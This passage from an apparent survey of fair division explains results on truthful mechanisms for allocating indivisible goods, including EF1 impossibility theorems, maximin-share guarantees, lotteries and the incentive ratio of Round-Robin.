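Relaxing EF1 to ignore any fixed number of goods does not remove the impossibility. Bu and Tao (2024), in *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods*, considered allocations in which agent $i$'s envy of agent $j$ disappears once we add $u$ goods to $i$'s bundle and remove $v$ goods from $j$'s. EF1 is the case $u=0$, $v=1$. They showed that for any fixed $u$ and $v$, no deterministic truthful mechanism that allocates all goods can guarantee this, even for two agents.

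The reasoning is like that for EF1. Let $s=u+v$. Suppose Ann controlled $s+1$ goods, and both agents valued these goods equally and everything else at almost nothing. Ann would get all of them, and after the adjustment Ben would have $u$ valuable goods against her $u+1$. So neither agent can control more than $s$ goods at once.

Each good is controlled individually by Ann or Ben, so if there are at least $6s+2$ goods, one agent, say Ann, individually controls more than $3s$. Suppose Ann values these goods at 1 each and the rest at almost nothing. She gets at most $s$ of them, and Ben gets more than $2s$. Adding $u$ goods to her bundle brings her to at most $s+u$, while removing $v$ from Ben's leaves him with more than $2s-v=s+u$.

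For EF1, this argument proves impossibility only when there are at least eight goods, although five are enough for the result to hold. But the argument also works when we allow any fixed number of goods to be added or removed before checking for envy. For example, even if we can add ten goods and remove ten, no truthful mechanism succeeds once there are 122 goods.

### More than two agents

These results do not automatically extend to three agents. The usual approach would be to take a three-agent mechanism and suppose that the third agent wants nothing, which leaves a mechanism for the other two. But the original mechanism may still give the third agent some goods. The two-agent mechanism then leaves those goods unallocated, a case the two-agent theorem does not cover. The 2018 paper by Amanatidis and colleagues describes a large family of truthful mechanisms for many agents, in which one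 agent's choice can determine the rule for dividing what she leaves, but it does not show that these are the only truthful mechanisms.

Babaioff and Manaker Morag (2024), in *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency*, made progress by adding two conditions.

- A mechanism is *non-bossy* if no agent can change what others get without changing what she gets herself. Suppose Ann takes her favourite good, Ben automatically gets Ann's second favourite, and Cleo gets the rest. This rule is truthful but bossy, because Ann can change Ben's bundle by reordering the goods she will not receive.
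- A mechanism is *neutral* if the names of the goods do not matter. If all agents exchange the car and the clock in their reports, the two goods change places in the allocation as well. A mechanism that fixes a list for each agent in advance is usually not neutral.

Round-Robin satisfies both conditions when no agent is indifferent between goods, so the conditions do not rule out the procedures people normally use. When there are two agents and all goods are handed out, every mechanism is non-bossy, because one agent's bundle determines the other's.

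Babaioff and Manaker Morag proved that when no agent is indifferent between two bundles, the truthful, neutral and non-bossy mechanisms are exactly the *serial-quota mechanisms*. Such a mechanism fixes an order of the agents and a quota of goods for each. Each agent, in that order, picks her whole quota at once from the remaining goods. Serial dictatorship is the case in which the first agent's quota is all $m$ goods. The quotas need not add up to $m$, so the theorem also covers mechanisms that leave goods unallocated.

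The proof starts with agents who value each good more than all the goods they rank below it combined. For these agents, the three conditions imply Pareto optimality, which in turn implies the serial quotas. A version of the argument about control then extends the result to other preferences. To allow for unallocated goods, Babaioff and Manaker Morag add an imaginary agent who receives whatever is left.

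Under EF1, every agent except the last can have a quota of at most one. If an earlier agent had a quota of two and everyone ranked the goods alike, she could take two very valuable goods and leave nothing of comparable value to those after her, who would envy her even after one good was removed. The last agent can have a quota of at most two, because if she received three goods of nearly equal value, an agent with one such good would still envy her after one was removed. A truthful, neutral and non-bossy mechanism that guarantees EF1 therefore hands out at most $n+1$ goods.

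Quotas of 1, ..., 1, 2 do work for $n+1$ goods. Each of the first $n-1$ agents chooses while both goods that the last agent will receive are still available, so she likes her own good at least as much as either of them. Removing one of the last agent's goods therefore ends any envy towards that agent. Every other agent has a single good, and removing it leaves nothing to envy. With more than $n+1$ goods, the mechanism has to throw away the extras, so the ten siblings with 1,400 items would keep 11.

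The limit of $n+1$ depends on neutrality. Suppose we fix two groups of $n$ goods in advance, and each agent picks one good from each group, in the order $1,\dots,n$ for the first group and the reverse for the second. This is truthful because an agent's pick in one group does not affect what she can get from the other. It is also EF1 because, of any two agents, each picks before the other in one group, so removing the other agent's good from the remaining group ends any envy. The mechanism hands out $2n$ goods and is non-bossy. With two agents, it is the EF1 mechanism for four goods described above.

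Maximin shares allow more goods, but the guarantee is again poor. If the agents before the last take $n$ or more goods between them, they may take all the goods that the last agent wants. If she wants exactly $n$ goods, equally, her maximin share is positive and she gets nothing. So the earlier agents must have quotas of one, and the best mechanism gives the last agent everything else. The second-to-last agent then gets only one good. In the worst case she values $n-2$ goods very highly, the other agents take these before her turn, and she is left with one of the remaining $m-n+2$ goods, all of which she values equally. Her guarantee is therefore

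$$\frac{1}{\lfloor (m-n+2)/2\rfloor}$$

of her maximin share. For four brothers and 30 pieces of furniture, that is 1/14. No truthful, neutral and non-bossy mechanism does better when there are at least $n+2$ goods, even if it may throw some away. For honest agents, some algorithms guarantee 7/9 of the maximin share for any number of agents and goods.

### Which assumptions matter

The statement that truthfulness and EF1 are incompatible combines several theorems with different assumptions, as the table shows.

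| Result | Proved by | Agents | Assumes a deterministic mechanism | Assumes all goods are handed out | Assumes neutral and non-bossy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No EF1 from five goods on | Amanatidis and colleagues (2018) | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| No fixed number of added and removed goods is enough | Bu and Tao | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| EF1 for at most $n+1$ goods | Babaioff and Manaker Morag | any number | yes | no | yes |
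| At most 2/3, 6/7 or 9/10 of the maximin share | Babaioff and Frosh | 2, 3, or more | no | no | no |

If a mechanism doesn't have to hand out all the goods, EF1 is trivial, because giving nobody anything is truthful and EF1. A slightly better mechanism for two agents allocates only four goods, chosen in advance, and throws away the rest. This may still not count as fair. If the goods are nearly identical, Babaioff and Manaker Morag's limit means that each agent gets at most two, however many goods there are.

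For three or more agents, Babaioff and Manaker Morag's theorem assumes neutrality and non-bossiness, and they left open how much fairness a truthful mechanism can guarantee without these conditions. For a given number of agents above two, the theorem therefore does not rule out a truthful EF1 mechanism that depends on the names of the goods or lets one agent's report change other agents' bundles without changing its own. No single truthful EF1 mechanism can work for every number of agents, however, because the impossibility for two agents needs neither condition.

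The impossibility of truthful EF1 with two agents depends on determinism, because Bu and Tao found a lottery over EF1 allocations in which no agent can raise her expected value by lying. Even with lotteries allowed, *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation* (Babaioff and Frosh, 2026) proves limits on truthful mechanisms that must meet their maximin-share guarantee in every outcome. These mechanisms may also discard goods and need not be neutral or non-bossy. None can guarantee more than 2/3 of the maximin share with two agents, 6/7 with three, or 9/10 with four or more. The 9/10 limit holds even when all agents have the same publicly known ranking of the goods and can lie only about how much they value each one.

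Babaioff and Frosh obtain this limit with only $n+5$ goods. With that many goods, some allocation always gives every agent her full maximin share, so the loss comes entirely from the agents' freedom to lie. The same limits apply to deterministic mechanisms, which are a special case of lotteries. With three or more agents, these limits are far weaker than the limit for neutral and non-bossy deterministic mechanisms, which falls towards zero as goods are added.

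The last assumption is that agents may have any additive values. Allowing a wider class would not help, because a mechanism for the wider class must also work for additive values. Narrower classes can help. For example, if each agent values every bundle at either 0 or 1, *Fair Division Under Boolean Valuations* (2026) gives a deterministic truthful mechanism that always satisfies one version of EFX. The impossibility results also concern the worst case. When values are independent random draws, Halpern and colleagues construct truthful mechanisms whose allocations are envy-free with probability approaching 1 as the number of goods grows.

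## Which weaker demands make honesty and fairness compatible?

The impossibility theorems for EF1 apply to deterministic mechanisms that must be truthful for every additive valuation, whatever the other agents report. Researchers have relaxed these requirements one at a time, and each relaxation recovers a different amount of fairness.

### Goods worth 0 or 1

Suppose each agent either wants a good or doesn't, and values all the goods she wants equally. On a site like Spliddit, she would tick the items she wants instead of dividing points among the items. For these valuations, *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (Halpern, Psomas and colleagues, 2020) gives a deterministic mechanism that is truthful, EF1 and Pareto optimal.

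1. Each agent reports which goods she wants. The mechanism discards any good that nobody wants.
2. It gives every other good to some agent who wants it.
3. It looks for a chain of agents in which each wants a good that the next one holds, and the last holds at least two more goods than the first. Each agent in the chain takes the good she wants from the next. The first agent gains a good, the last loses one, and the others come out even. The mechanism repeats this until no such chain exists.
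4. It goes through the agents in a fixed order. If a chain leads from an agent to a later one who has exactly one more good, it passes goods along that chain too.

The result maximises *Nash welfare*, the product of the agents' values. It also makes the smallest value as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

For example, suppose Ann wants the car, the clock and the lamp, Ben wants the car, the clock and the desk, Cleo wants only the desk, and nobody wants the mirror. Step 2 might give Ann all three goods she wants, Ben the desk and Cleo nothing. Cleo wants none of Ann's goods, but she wants Ben's desk and Ben wants Ann's car, so the desk moves to Cleo and the car moves to Ben. Ann now has two goods and the others have one each. If Ann comes first in the fixed order, the mechanism stops there. If Ben comes first, he also takes the clock, and Ann keeps only the lamp.

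The mechanism compares agents by how many goods they receive, so an agent does not look poorer by hiding that she wants a good. If she claims a good she does not want, she may get it, and it then counts against her when the mechanism looks for chains. Halpern and colleagues' full proof also shows that no group of agents can misreport so that all its members gain.

Without the discarding in step 1, an agent could gain by lying. Suppose Ben comes first and unwanted goods go to Ann. If she hid her wish for the lamp, the mechanism would give each agent one wanted good, so Ann would get the car or the clock. She would also get the lamp as a leftover, and so have two goods she wants instead of one. Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2020), in *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations*, found the same mechanism independently and showed that its allocations are EFX. They also proved that no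 deterministic truthful mechanism can be EFX and maximise total value if it has to hand out every good, even with two agents.

### Wider classes of values

The mechanism also works for some values that are not additive. In Babaioff, Ezra and Feige's example, a museum assigns shifts to students. Each student wants as many shifts as possible but cannot work two on the same day, so a second shift on a day adds nothing. These are *matroid-rank* values, meaning that they are submodular and each extra good adds 0 or 1. The mechanism stays truthful and EFX for all such values, and Barman and Verma (2021) showed in *Truthful and Fair Mechanisms for Matroid-Rank Valuations* that it also resists manipulation by groups.

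For matroid-rank values, some Pareto optimal allocation always gives every agent her full maximin share. But Barman and Verma proved that no truthful mechanism can always find such an allocation if its outcome doesn't depend on how the goods are numbered. The museum's mechanism guarantees each agent half of her maximin share.

*Fair Division Under Boolean Valuations* studies agents who value each bundle at 0 or 1, like an heir who only cares whether she can furnish a bedroom. An agent is satisfied if she receives a bundle she reported valuing at 1. The mechanism satisfies as many agents as possible. It breaks ties by choosing an allocation in which the satisfied agents hold the fewest goods, and then by a fixed ranking of allocations.

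This mechanism is truthful. Suppose honesty leads to an allocation $X$ that Ann values at 0, and a lie leads to $Y$, which she truly values at 1. If her lie includes the claim that $X$ is worth 1 or that $Y$ is worth 0, then $X$ now counts as satisfying more agents than $Y$. If she makes neither claim, the scores of $X$ and $Y$ are unchanged, so the mechanism still ranks $X$ above $Y$. Either way, $Y$ cannot be the outcome.

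The second criterion produces EFX. Suppose Ann gets nothing of value and would still value Ben's bundle at 1 after losing some good $g$. The mechanism could then give Ann that bundle without $g$, and give Ben $g$ and Ann's old goods. This would satisfy at least as many agents, and if the number stayed the same, the satisfied agents would hold fewer goods. The mechanism would have chosen that allocation instead.

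These results depend on agents being exactly indifferent among the goods they want. Babaioff, Ezra and Feige let wanted goods be worth anything between 1 and $1+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ so small that an agent always prefers more wanted goods to fewer. No deterministic truthful mechanism can then hand out all wanted goods and guarantee at least one to every agent who wants at least $n$ of them.

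### Lotteries and two kinds of guarantee

Randomization helps make honesty and fairness compatible even when agents may have any additive values. A randomized mechanism is *truthful in expectation* if no agent can raise her expected value over the mechanism's random draw by misreporting, whatever the others report. An agent who cares about more than her expected value, such as a risk-averse one, may still want to lie.

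A mechanism that picks one of several truthful deterministic mechanisms at random satisfies a stronger condition than truthfulness in expectation, because an agent has no reason to lie even if she knows the draw in advance. But every outcome still comes from a truthful deterministic mechanism, so the earlier impossibility results apply. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag, 2026) therefore uses the weaker condition, as do the other papers on additive values below.

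A randomized mechanism can also be fair *ex ante*, meaning in expected value before the draw, or *ex post*, meaning in every allocation the draw can produce. A lottery that gives the whole estate to one random sibling is truthful and envy-free ex ante, but ex post the others get nothing.

If goods are worth 0 or 1 and the mechanism above draws its order of agents at random, nobody envies anybody ex ante, and every outcome is still EFX. The same holds for Boolean values if the mechanism draws uniformly among the tied allocations.

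For two agents with additive values, Bu and Tao's mechanism splits the goods into two bundles so that the allocation is EF1 for both agents whichever bundle each receives, then tosses a coin to decide who gets which. One way to find the split is to pair Ann's first and second favourite goods, her third and fourth, and so on, then do the same for Ben, adding a worthless good if the number of goods is odd. The split must put the two goods of every pair into different bundles.

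Suppose Ann ranks the goods car, clock, desk, lamp, and Ben ranks them clock, desk, car, lamp. Ann's pairs are car–clock and desk–lamp, and Ben's are clock–desk and car–lamp. The bundles are then {car, desk} and {clock, lamp}, which separate the goods in every pair. Such a split always exists. If we draw a line between the goods in each pair, every good has one line from Ann and one from Ben, so the lines form loops that alternate between Ann's lines and Ben's. Each loop therefore has an even number of goods, which we can assign to the two bundles alternately as we go around it.

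The split is EF1 for both agents for the same reason that Round-Robin's is, with pairs in place of rounds. The mechanism is truthful because each agent gets each good with probability 1/2, so her expected value is half her total whatever she reports. She still has a reason to report honestly, because otherwise she cannot be sure that the outcome is EF1 by her true values.

Equal chances are not enough for three agents. Bu and Tao's counterexample has four goods.

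| | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $g_3$ | $g_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a lottery over EF1 allocations gives each agent each good with probability 1/3. Agent 1 must always get at least one of $g_1$, $g_3$ and $g_4$, because otherwise she has at most $g_2$, worth 1 to her, and another agent has two of the three, which violates EF1. She gets one of these three goods in expectation, so she must always get exactly one. For the same reason, agent 2 always gets exactly one of $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$, and agent 3 always gets exactly one of $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$.

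Now suppose agent 3 gets $g_3$, so that the others share $g_1$ and $g_2$. If agent 3 also had $g_4$, agent 1 would have a bundle worth 2 and would value agent 3's at 4 after one good is removed. So $g_4$ goes to agent 1 or agent 2, and by symmetry we can suppose it is agent 1. She can't also have $g_1$, so agent 2 gets it. Agent 2 also needs one of her own three goods, and only $g_2$ is left. Agent 3 then has a good worth 2 and values agent 2's bundle at 4 even after one good is removed, so the allocation is not EF1.

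In Bu and Tao's randomized mechanism for three agents, the reports slightly affect the probabilities. In every outcome, any envy disappears after adding one good to the envious agent's bundle and removing one from the envied agent's, a weaker guarantee than EF1. For any number of agents, they showed that a lottery with equal probabilities can guarantee PROP1 and $1/n$ of the maximin share ex post.

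Lotteries do not always make Pareto optimality possible. If every good is worth one of two values to each agent, such as 5 or 3, Bu and Tao give a mechanism that is truthful in expectation, EF1 and Pareto optimal. With three possible values, a mechanism that is truthful in expectation and Pareto optimal cannot guarantee even the weaker versions of EF1 that allow a fixed number of goods to be added and removed. This holds already for two agents.

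### Larger maximin-share guarantees

Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag proved that no lottery with equal chances can guarantee more than $1/n$ of the maximin share ex post, so a better mechanism has to respond to the reports. Theirs starts from a truthful but very unequal procedure: the agents pick one good each in a fixed order, and the last one also takes everything left over. Averaging over the $n$ rotations of the order gives each agent a certain chance of getting each good. The mechanism then replaces this lottery with another that has the same chances but only produces more balanced allocations. For additive values, an agent's expected value depends only on her chances, so honesty is still optimal. The ex post guarantee is

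$$\frac{1}{H_{n-1}+2},\qquad H_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k,$$

of the maximin share. The mechanism uses only rankings, and no algorithm that does so can guarantee more than $1/H_n$, even when agents are honest. For two agents, a separate mechanism guarantees 2/3.

*Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, 2026) obtains a guarantee that does not shrink as the number of agents grows. Each agent nominates her $n-1$ favourite goods. Her chance of getting each good starts at $1/n$, rises by $1/n$ if she nominated it, and falls by $1/(n(n-1))$ for each other agent who nominated it. Suppose Ann and Ben nominate the car and the clock, and Cleo nominates the car and the desk. Their chances are then as follows.

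| | car | clock | desk | any other good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Ben | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Cleo | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Ann's report affects only the bonus, which adds $1/n$ of the value of the goods she nominates. She therefore does best by nominating her true favourites. The rule is also envy-free ex ante. If $T_i$ is the set of goods that agent $i$ nominates, her expected value for her own bundle exceeds her expected value for agent $j$'s by

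$$\frac{v_i(T_i)-v_i(T_j)}{n-1},$$

which cannot be negative, because no set of $n-1$ goods is worth more to her than $T_i$.

The hard part is finding a lottery that has exactly these chances and is fair ex post. Ma and colleagues first assign valuable goods at random, giving each agent at most one, which is enough to meet her guarantee. Agents who miss out get a share of the less valuable goods to compensate. This step uses the reported values as well as the rankings. In every outcome, each agent gets at least 1/6 of her maximin share.

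The newest guarantee is not always the largest, as the table shows for various numbers of agents.

| Agents | Bu and Tao | Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.207 | 0.167 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.139 | 0.167 |

The constant 1/6 becomes the best of the three guarantees at 32 agents. For ten siblings, Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag's mechanism guarantees more ex post than Ma and colleagues' mechanism. But it guarantees only a proportional share ex ante, while Ma and colleagues' mechanism is envy-free ex ante.

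### Random values instead of worst cases

Even a deterministic truthful mechanism can do well when the values are random. Suppose two agents divide 400 goods, and each agent's value for each good is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. We sort the goods into 200 pairs in advance. Ann chooses one good from each of 100 pairs, Ben chooses one from each of the remaining 100, and the agent who isn't choosing gets the good left over, so neither has a reason to lie.

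In the pairs where Ann chooses, she gets the good she prefers, worth 2/3 to her on average, and Ben gets one worth 1/3 to her. In the pairs where Ben chooses, both goods are worth 1/2 to her on average, because his taste is unrelated to hers. She therefore expects her own bundle to be worth about 117 to her and Ben's about 83. The difference of 33 has a standard deviation of about 5, so envy is extremely unlikely. In the worst case, the same mechanism fails badly, because Ben may want only three goods and Ann may take all three.

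The 2026 paper by Halpern and colleagues measured how much requiring truthfulness reduces total value under such random draws. For two agents, there is a distribution for which no truthful mechanism achieves more than about 85.4% of the largest possible total in expectation, and one mechanism reaches this fraction for every distribution. The loss occurs partly because an agent who picks does not know which goods the other values highly. For more agents, the paper proves a guarantee of about 74.5%, or of 50% together with a probability of envy-freeness that approaches 1 as the number of goods grows.

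Independent draws are a poor model when agents tend to value the same goods, as when everyone in a family loves the same piano. *Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division* (Garg, Narayan and Shen, 2025) allows the agents' values for a good to be correlated. It requires only that average values do not approach 0 and that any two agents disagree, on average, by at least a fixed amount about each good. Its mechanism is truthful in expectation, and the outcome is envy-free with high probability once the number of goods is of the order of $n\log n$.

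The mechanism turns each agent's reported values into bids that add up to 1. If agents simply shared each good in proportion to their bids, an agent's best bid would depend on what the others bid. The mechanism therefore adds a dummy agent who tops up the bids on every good to $n$, then divides the dummy's share equally among the real agents. Suppose Ann bids 0.2 on the first of two goods and Ben bids 0.4. The dummy bids 1.4, so Ann gets 0.1 of the good, Ben gets 0.2, and each receives half of the dummy's 0.7. Ann ends up with 0.45 and Ben with 0.55. With the dummy, raising Ann's bid by a given amount has the same effect on her share whatever Ben bids. A final draw turns the shares into whole goods.

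Real division problems are often easier than the worst case. Garg and colleagues cite an analysis of Spliddit which found that an envy-free allocation exists for over 70% of submitted problems, and for 93% of those with at least three times as many goods as agents. Nobody ran a truthful mechanism on those problems, so the figures show only that such allocations exist.

### Honesty when agents know little about each other

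Under a truthful mechanism, an agent cannot gain by lying, even if she knows every other report. The weaker condition of *Bayesian incentive compatibility* requires only that honesty be her best choice on average over the others' possible values, provided that they are honest too. The mechanism itself need not randomise, because the average is over the others' values.

Gkatzelis, Psomas and colleagues (2023), in *Getting More by Knowing Less*, showed that a variant of Round-Robin meets this condition. The only change is that an agent passes when every remaining good is worth 0 to her. Every outcome is EF1. The result assumes *neutral* beliefs, meaning that each agent thinks every other agent is equally likely to rank the goods in any order.

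Suppose Ann picks first against Ben and values the car at 10, the clock at 9, the desk at 3 and the lamp at 2. If she is honest, she takes the car first. Ben is then equally likely to pick any of the other three goods, so she gets the clock with probability 2/3 and the desk with probability 1/3. Her expected value is $10+6+1=17$. If she takes the clock first, she gets the car with probability 2/3, and her expected value falls to about 16.7. But if she knew that Ben's favourite was the clock and that he ranked the car last, she could take the clock first and the car second, for a total of 19 instead of the 13 she would get by being honest.

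The general proof has the same structure. Under neutral beliefs, an agent's chance of getting a good depends only on where she ranks it, and ranking it higher never lowers that chance. Her report only decides which good gets which chance, so she does best by ranking the goods from most to least valuable to her.

Neutral beliefs are a reasonable assumption for strangers dividing goods with no obvious favourite, but a poor one for divorcing spouses or for heirs who all know that the car is the most desirable item in the estate.

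Some fair rules fail even Bayesian incentive compatibility. Gkatzelis and colleagues considered two agents who each spread one point over two goods, with every split equally likely. If both prefer the same good, maximising Nash welfare gives it to the agent who reports the higher value for it. Both therefore gain by exaggerating, even if they know nothing about each other. However, when values are drawn independently from a common distribution, Halpern and colleagues (2026) construct a Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism that comes as close as desired to the largest total value. The mechanism is also envy-free with high probability and works without prior knowledge of the distribution.

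A still weaker condition rules out only lies that look better than honesty to an agent who doesn't calculate probabilities. A lie is an *obvious manipulation* if its best possible outcome is better than honesty's best, or its worst possible outcome is better than honesty's worst.

Ordinary Round-Robin has no obvious manipulations. In the best case for an honest agent, the others want none of her favourites, so she gets as many of them as she has turns, and no lie can improve on that. In the worst case, the others rank the goods exactly as she does, and lying doesn't help because they take her best remaining goods while she spends turns on worse ones. Round-Robin can be inefficient, but in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (2022), Psomas and Verma proved that a mechanism can be EF1, Pareto optimal and free of obvious manipulations.

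Under this condition, Ann can still take the clock first when she knows Ben's ranking. A different quantity, the incentive ratio, measures how much an agent can gain from such knowledge.

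## How does an agent gain by misreporting to Round-Robin, and how much?

An agent can gain by misreporting even when there are only three goods. In an example from *Equilibria of Round-Robin* (Goldberg, Hollender and Tyrovolas, 2026), agents A and B pick in the order A, B, A.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If both agents report honestly, A takes x, B takes y, and A takes z, so A's bundle is worth 4 to her. Suppose instead that B stays honest and A ranks y first, then x, then z. A then takes y, B takes z, and A takes x. A's bundle is now worth 5 to her, while B's value for their own bundle falls from 3 to 2.

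The lie works because B likes x least, so A can leave x for later and use her first turn to take a good that B would otherwise have taken. With more agents, an agent can likewise gain by delaying a good that nobody else wants yet and first taking one that somebody else is about to take. Teams in American sports drafts do this with players. Goldberg and colleagues give the example of the Seattle Seahawks, who left the quarterback Russell Wilson for a later pick because other teams rated him less highly than they did.

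However, A needs to be right about B's ranking. If B ranks x first, then y, then z, he takes x as soon as A passes it over. A then gets y and z, worth 3, instead of the 4 she would have gotten by reporting honestly.

### The incentive ratio

The *incentive ratio* of a mechanism $f$ is the largest factor by which any agent can multiply her value by misreporting:

$$\sup\ \frac{v_i\big(f_i(b_i,b_{-i})\big)}{v_i\big(f_i(v_i,b_{-i})\big)}.$$

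The supremum covers all numbers of agents and goods, all values, all lies $b_i$ and all reports $b_{-i}$ by the other agents. A truthful mechanism has an incentive ratio of 1.

In the example, A's lie multiplies her value by 5/4. If she values x, y and z at 100, 99 and 0 instead, honesty gives her x and z, worth 100, and the lie gives her x and y, worth 199. With values of $V$, $V-1$ and 0, the factor is $(2V-1)/V$, which approaches 2 as $V$ grows. *Algorithms for Manipulating Sequential Allocation* (Xiao and Ling, 2019) uses an instance of this kind to show that no bound below 2 holds.

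They also proved that no agent can gain more than a factor of 2, and Flammini and Gilbert (2019), in *Parameterized Complexity of Manipulating Sequential Allocation*, found the same limit independently. Both results hold for every picking sequence. A shorter proof comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division*. It starts by replacing values with counts. Let $w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots\ge w_m$ be A's values in decreasing order, let $w_{m+1}=0$, and let $T_j$ be the set of her $j$ favourite goods. Her value for a bundle $S$ is then

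$$v(S)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}(w_j-w_{j+1})\,|S\cap T_j|.$$

So it is enough to show that, for each $j$, A gets at most twice as many of her $j$ favourite goods by lying as by reporting honestly.

Fix $j$, call the goods in $T_j$ wanted, and suppose A gets $U$ of them when she is honest. An honest A takes wanted goods as long as any remain. If she has only $U$ turns, she cannot get more than $U$ goods by lying. Otherwise, no wanted good remains at her turn $U+1$.

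We compare two runs of the procedure pick by pick up to that turn, one with A's honest report and one with her lie. A *leftover* is a good already taken in the honest run but not in the lying run.

- Each of A's turns adds at most one leftover, namely the good she takes in the honest run.
- The other agents' turns do not increase the number of leftovers. Suppose B takes $g$ in the honest run, and in the lying run he takes $h$ although $g$ is available. He must prefer $h$, so $h$ was already gone in the honest run. It was therefore a leftover, and $g$ replaces it.

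After $U$ of A's turns, there are at most $U$ leftovers. The honest run has used up all the wanted goods by then, so every wanted good still available in the lying run is a leftover. A has made $U$ picks so far and can collect at most $U$ more wanted goods, so A gets at most $2U$ wanted goods in total.

If A values no two goods equally, the factor is strictly below 2, because an honest agent always gets the best good available at her first turn and no lie can get her that good twice. With ties, the factor can be exactly 2. If A values x and y at 1 each and z at 0, and the alphabetical rule makes her take x first, she gets 1 if she reports honestly and 2 if she ranks y first.

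The limit on A's gain does not limit B's loss. If B valued y at 1,000 and z at 2, A's lie would lower the value of B's bundle by 998 points. Removing y from A's bundle would still eliminate B's envy, since the EF1 guarantee for an honest agent does not depend on what the others report.

### Could another fair mechanism leave less to gain?

Some other procedures let an agent gain by much more than a factor of 2. The EF1 algorithm that Lipton and colleagues published in 2004 gives each good in turn to an agent whom nobody envies, and has agents trade bundles whenever their envy forms a cycle. *Fair and Almost Truthful Mechanisms for Additive Valuations and Beyond* (Tao and Yang, 2023) shows that this algorithm's incentive ratio is infinite.

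They also show that any deterministic mechanism that hands out all goods and guarantees more than 1/2-EF1 has an incentive ratio of at least 1.5, which limits how far a rival to Round-Robin could improve on 2. The proof adapts the idea of control from the impossibility theorem for truthful mechanisms. Suppose there are two agents and seven goods, and the ratio is below 1.5. Then each good has one agent who controls it, meaning that she gets it whenever she values it at least 1.5 times as much as all the other goods combined, whatever the other agent reports. One agent, say A, therefore controls at least four goods. Let both agents value the other three at 0. The table lists values for the four goods that A controls, and what each agent must then receive.

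| Case | A's values | B's values | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | $g_1,g_2$ | $g_3,g_4$ |
| 2 | 10, 15, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | $g_1,g_2$ | $g_3,g_4$ |
| 3 | 10, 15, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 1, 1 | $g_1,g_2$ | $g_3,g_4$ |
| 4 | 15, 10, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 1, 1 | $g_1$ | $g_2$ |
| 5 | 15, 10, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 1, 1 | ? | ? |

In case 1, a split of three goods to one would be only 1/2-EF1, so each agent gets two. We can number the goods so that A gets $g_1$ and $g_2$. In case 2, A must get both of these goods again. With only one of them she would have at most 15, and she could get 25 by reporting her values from case 1. B still needs two goods, so he gets the other two.

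In case 3, A gets $g_2$ because she controls it. B must get both $g_3$ and $g_4$, since otherwise he could double his value by reporting as in case 2. He cannot also get $g_1$, because then B in case 2 would report as in case 3 and get three goods instead of two, increasing his value by a factor of exactly 1.5. In case 4, A gets $g_1$ because she controls it, and fairness requires that B get $g_2$.

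No allocation works in case 5. If A lacks $g_1$ or $g_2$, she gets at most 15 and can get 25 by reporting as in case 3. If she has both, B gets at most 2 and can get $g_2$, worth 10 to him, by reporting as in case 4.

The best incentive ratio of a deterministic EF1 mechanism for additive values is therefore at least 1.5 and at most 2, and Tao and Yang leave the exact value open. According to Huang and colleagues, Round-Robin was the only known fair mechanism for indivisible goods with a bounded incentive ratio as of 2025.

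### When values are not additive

Tao and Yang also studied wider classes of values, and there the gain from lying depends heavily on how goods combine.

Values are *cancelable* if removing the same good from two bundles never reverses a strict preference between them. Multiplicative values, where a bundle is worth the product of its goods' values, are one example. Suppose A has multiplicative values of 100, 99 and 1 for x, y and z. She gets x and z, worth 100, if she reports honestly, but x and y, worth 9,900, if she ranks y first. For cancelable values, Round-Robin is still EF1 for honest agents, but its incentive ratio is infinite.

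Any mechanism, not just Round-Robin, has an infinite incentive ratio if it guarantees a fixed fraction of EF1 for cancelable values, however small the fraction. Suppose such a mechanism had a finite ratio $R$. Take agents with additive values $v$ and give the mechanism the multiplicative values $e^{\delta v(S)}$, with a very large $\delta$. A gain by a factor of $R$ in these values is a gain of only $\ln R/\delta$ in the original ones, which is negligible. Similarly, a fixed fraction of EF1 in these values is nearly full EF1 in the original ones. This would give a mechanism for additive values that is almost EF1 and almost truthful, which the limit of 1.5 rules out.

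The infinite gains require that goods be worth more together than apart. If values are cancelable and also *subadditive*, meaning that two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values, Round-Robin's ratio is 2 again. Tao and Yang show that any bundle agent A can get by lying splits into two parts, and that the goods in each part can be paired with goods in her honest bundle that are worth at least as much. By cancelability, each part is worth at most as much as the honest bundle, so by subadditivity the whole is worth at most twice as much. The lower bound for all mechanisms is slightly higher than for additive values. Any mechanism that guarantees 0.618-EF1 has a ratio of at least 1.618, the golden ratio.

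When values are *submodular*, meaning that a good adds less to a larger bundle, the natural version of Round-Robin gives each agent, on her turn, the good that adds most to what she already has. This version guarantees only 1/2-EF1 and has an incentive ratio of $n$. The ratio cannot be higher because an honest agent who picks first gets at least $1/n$ of her value for all the goods.

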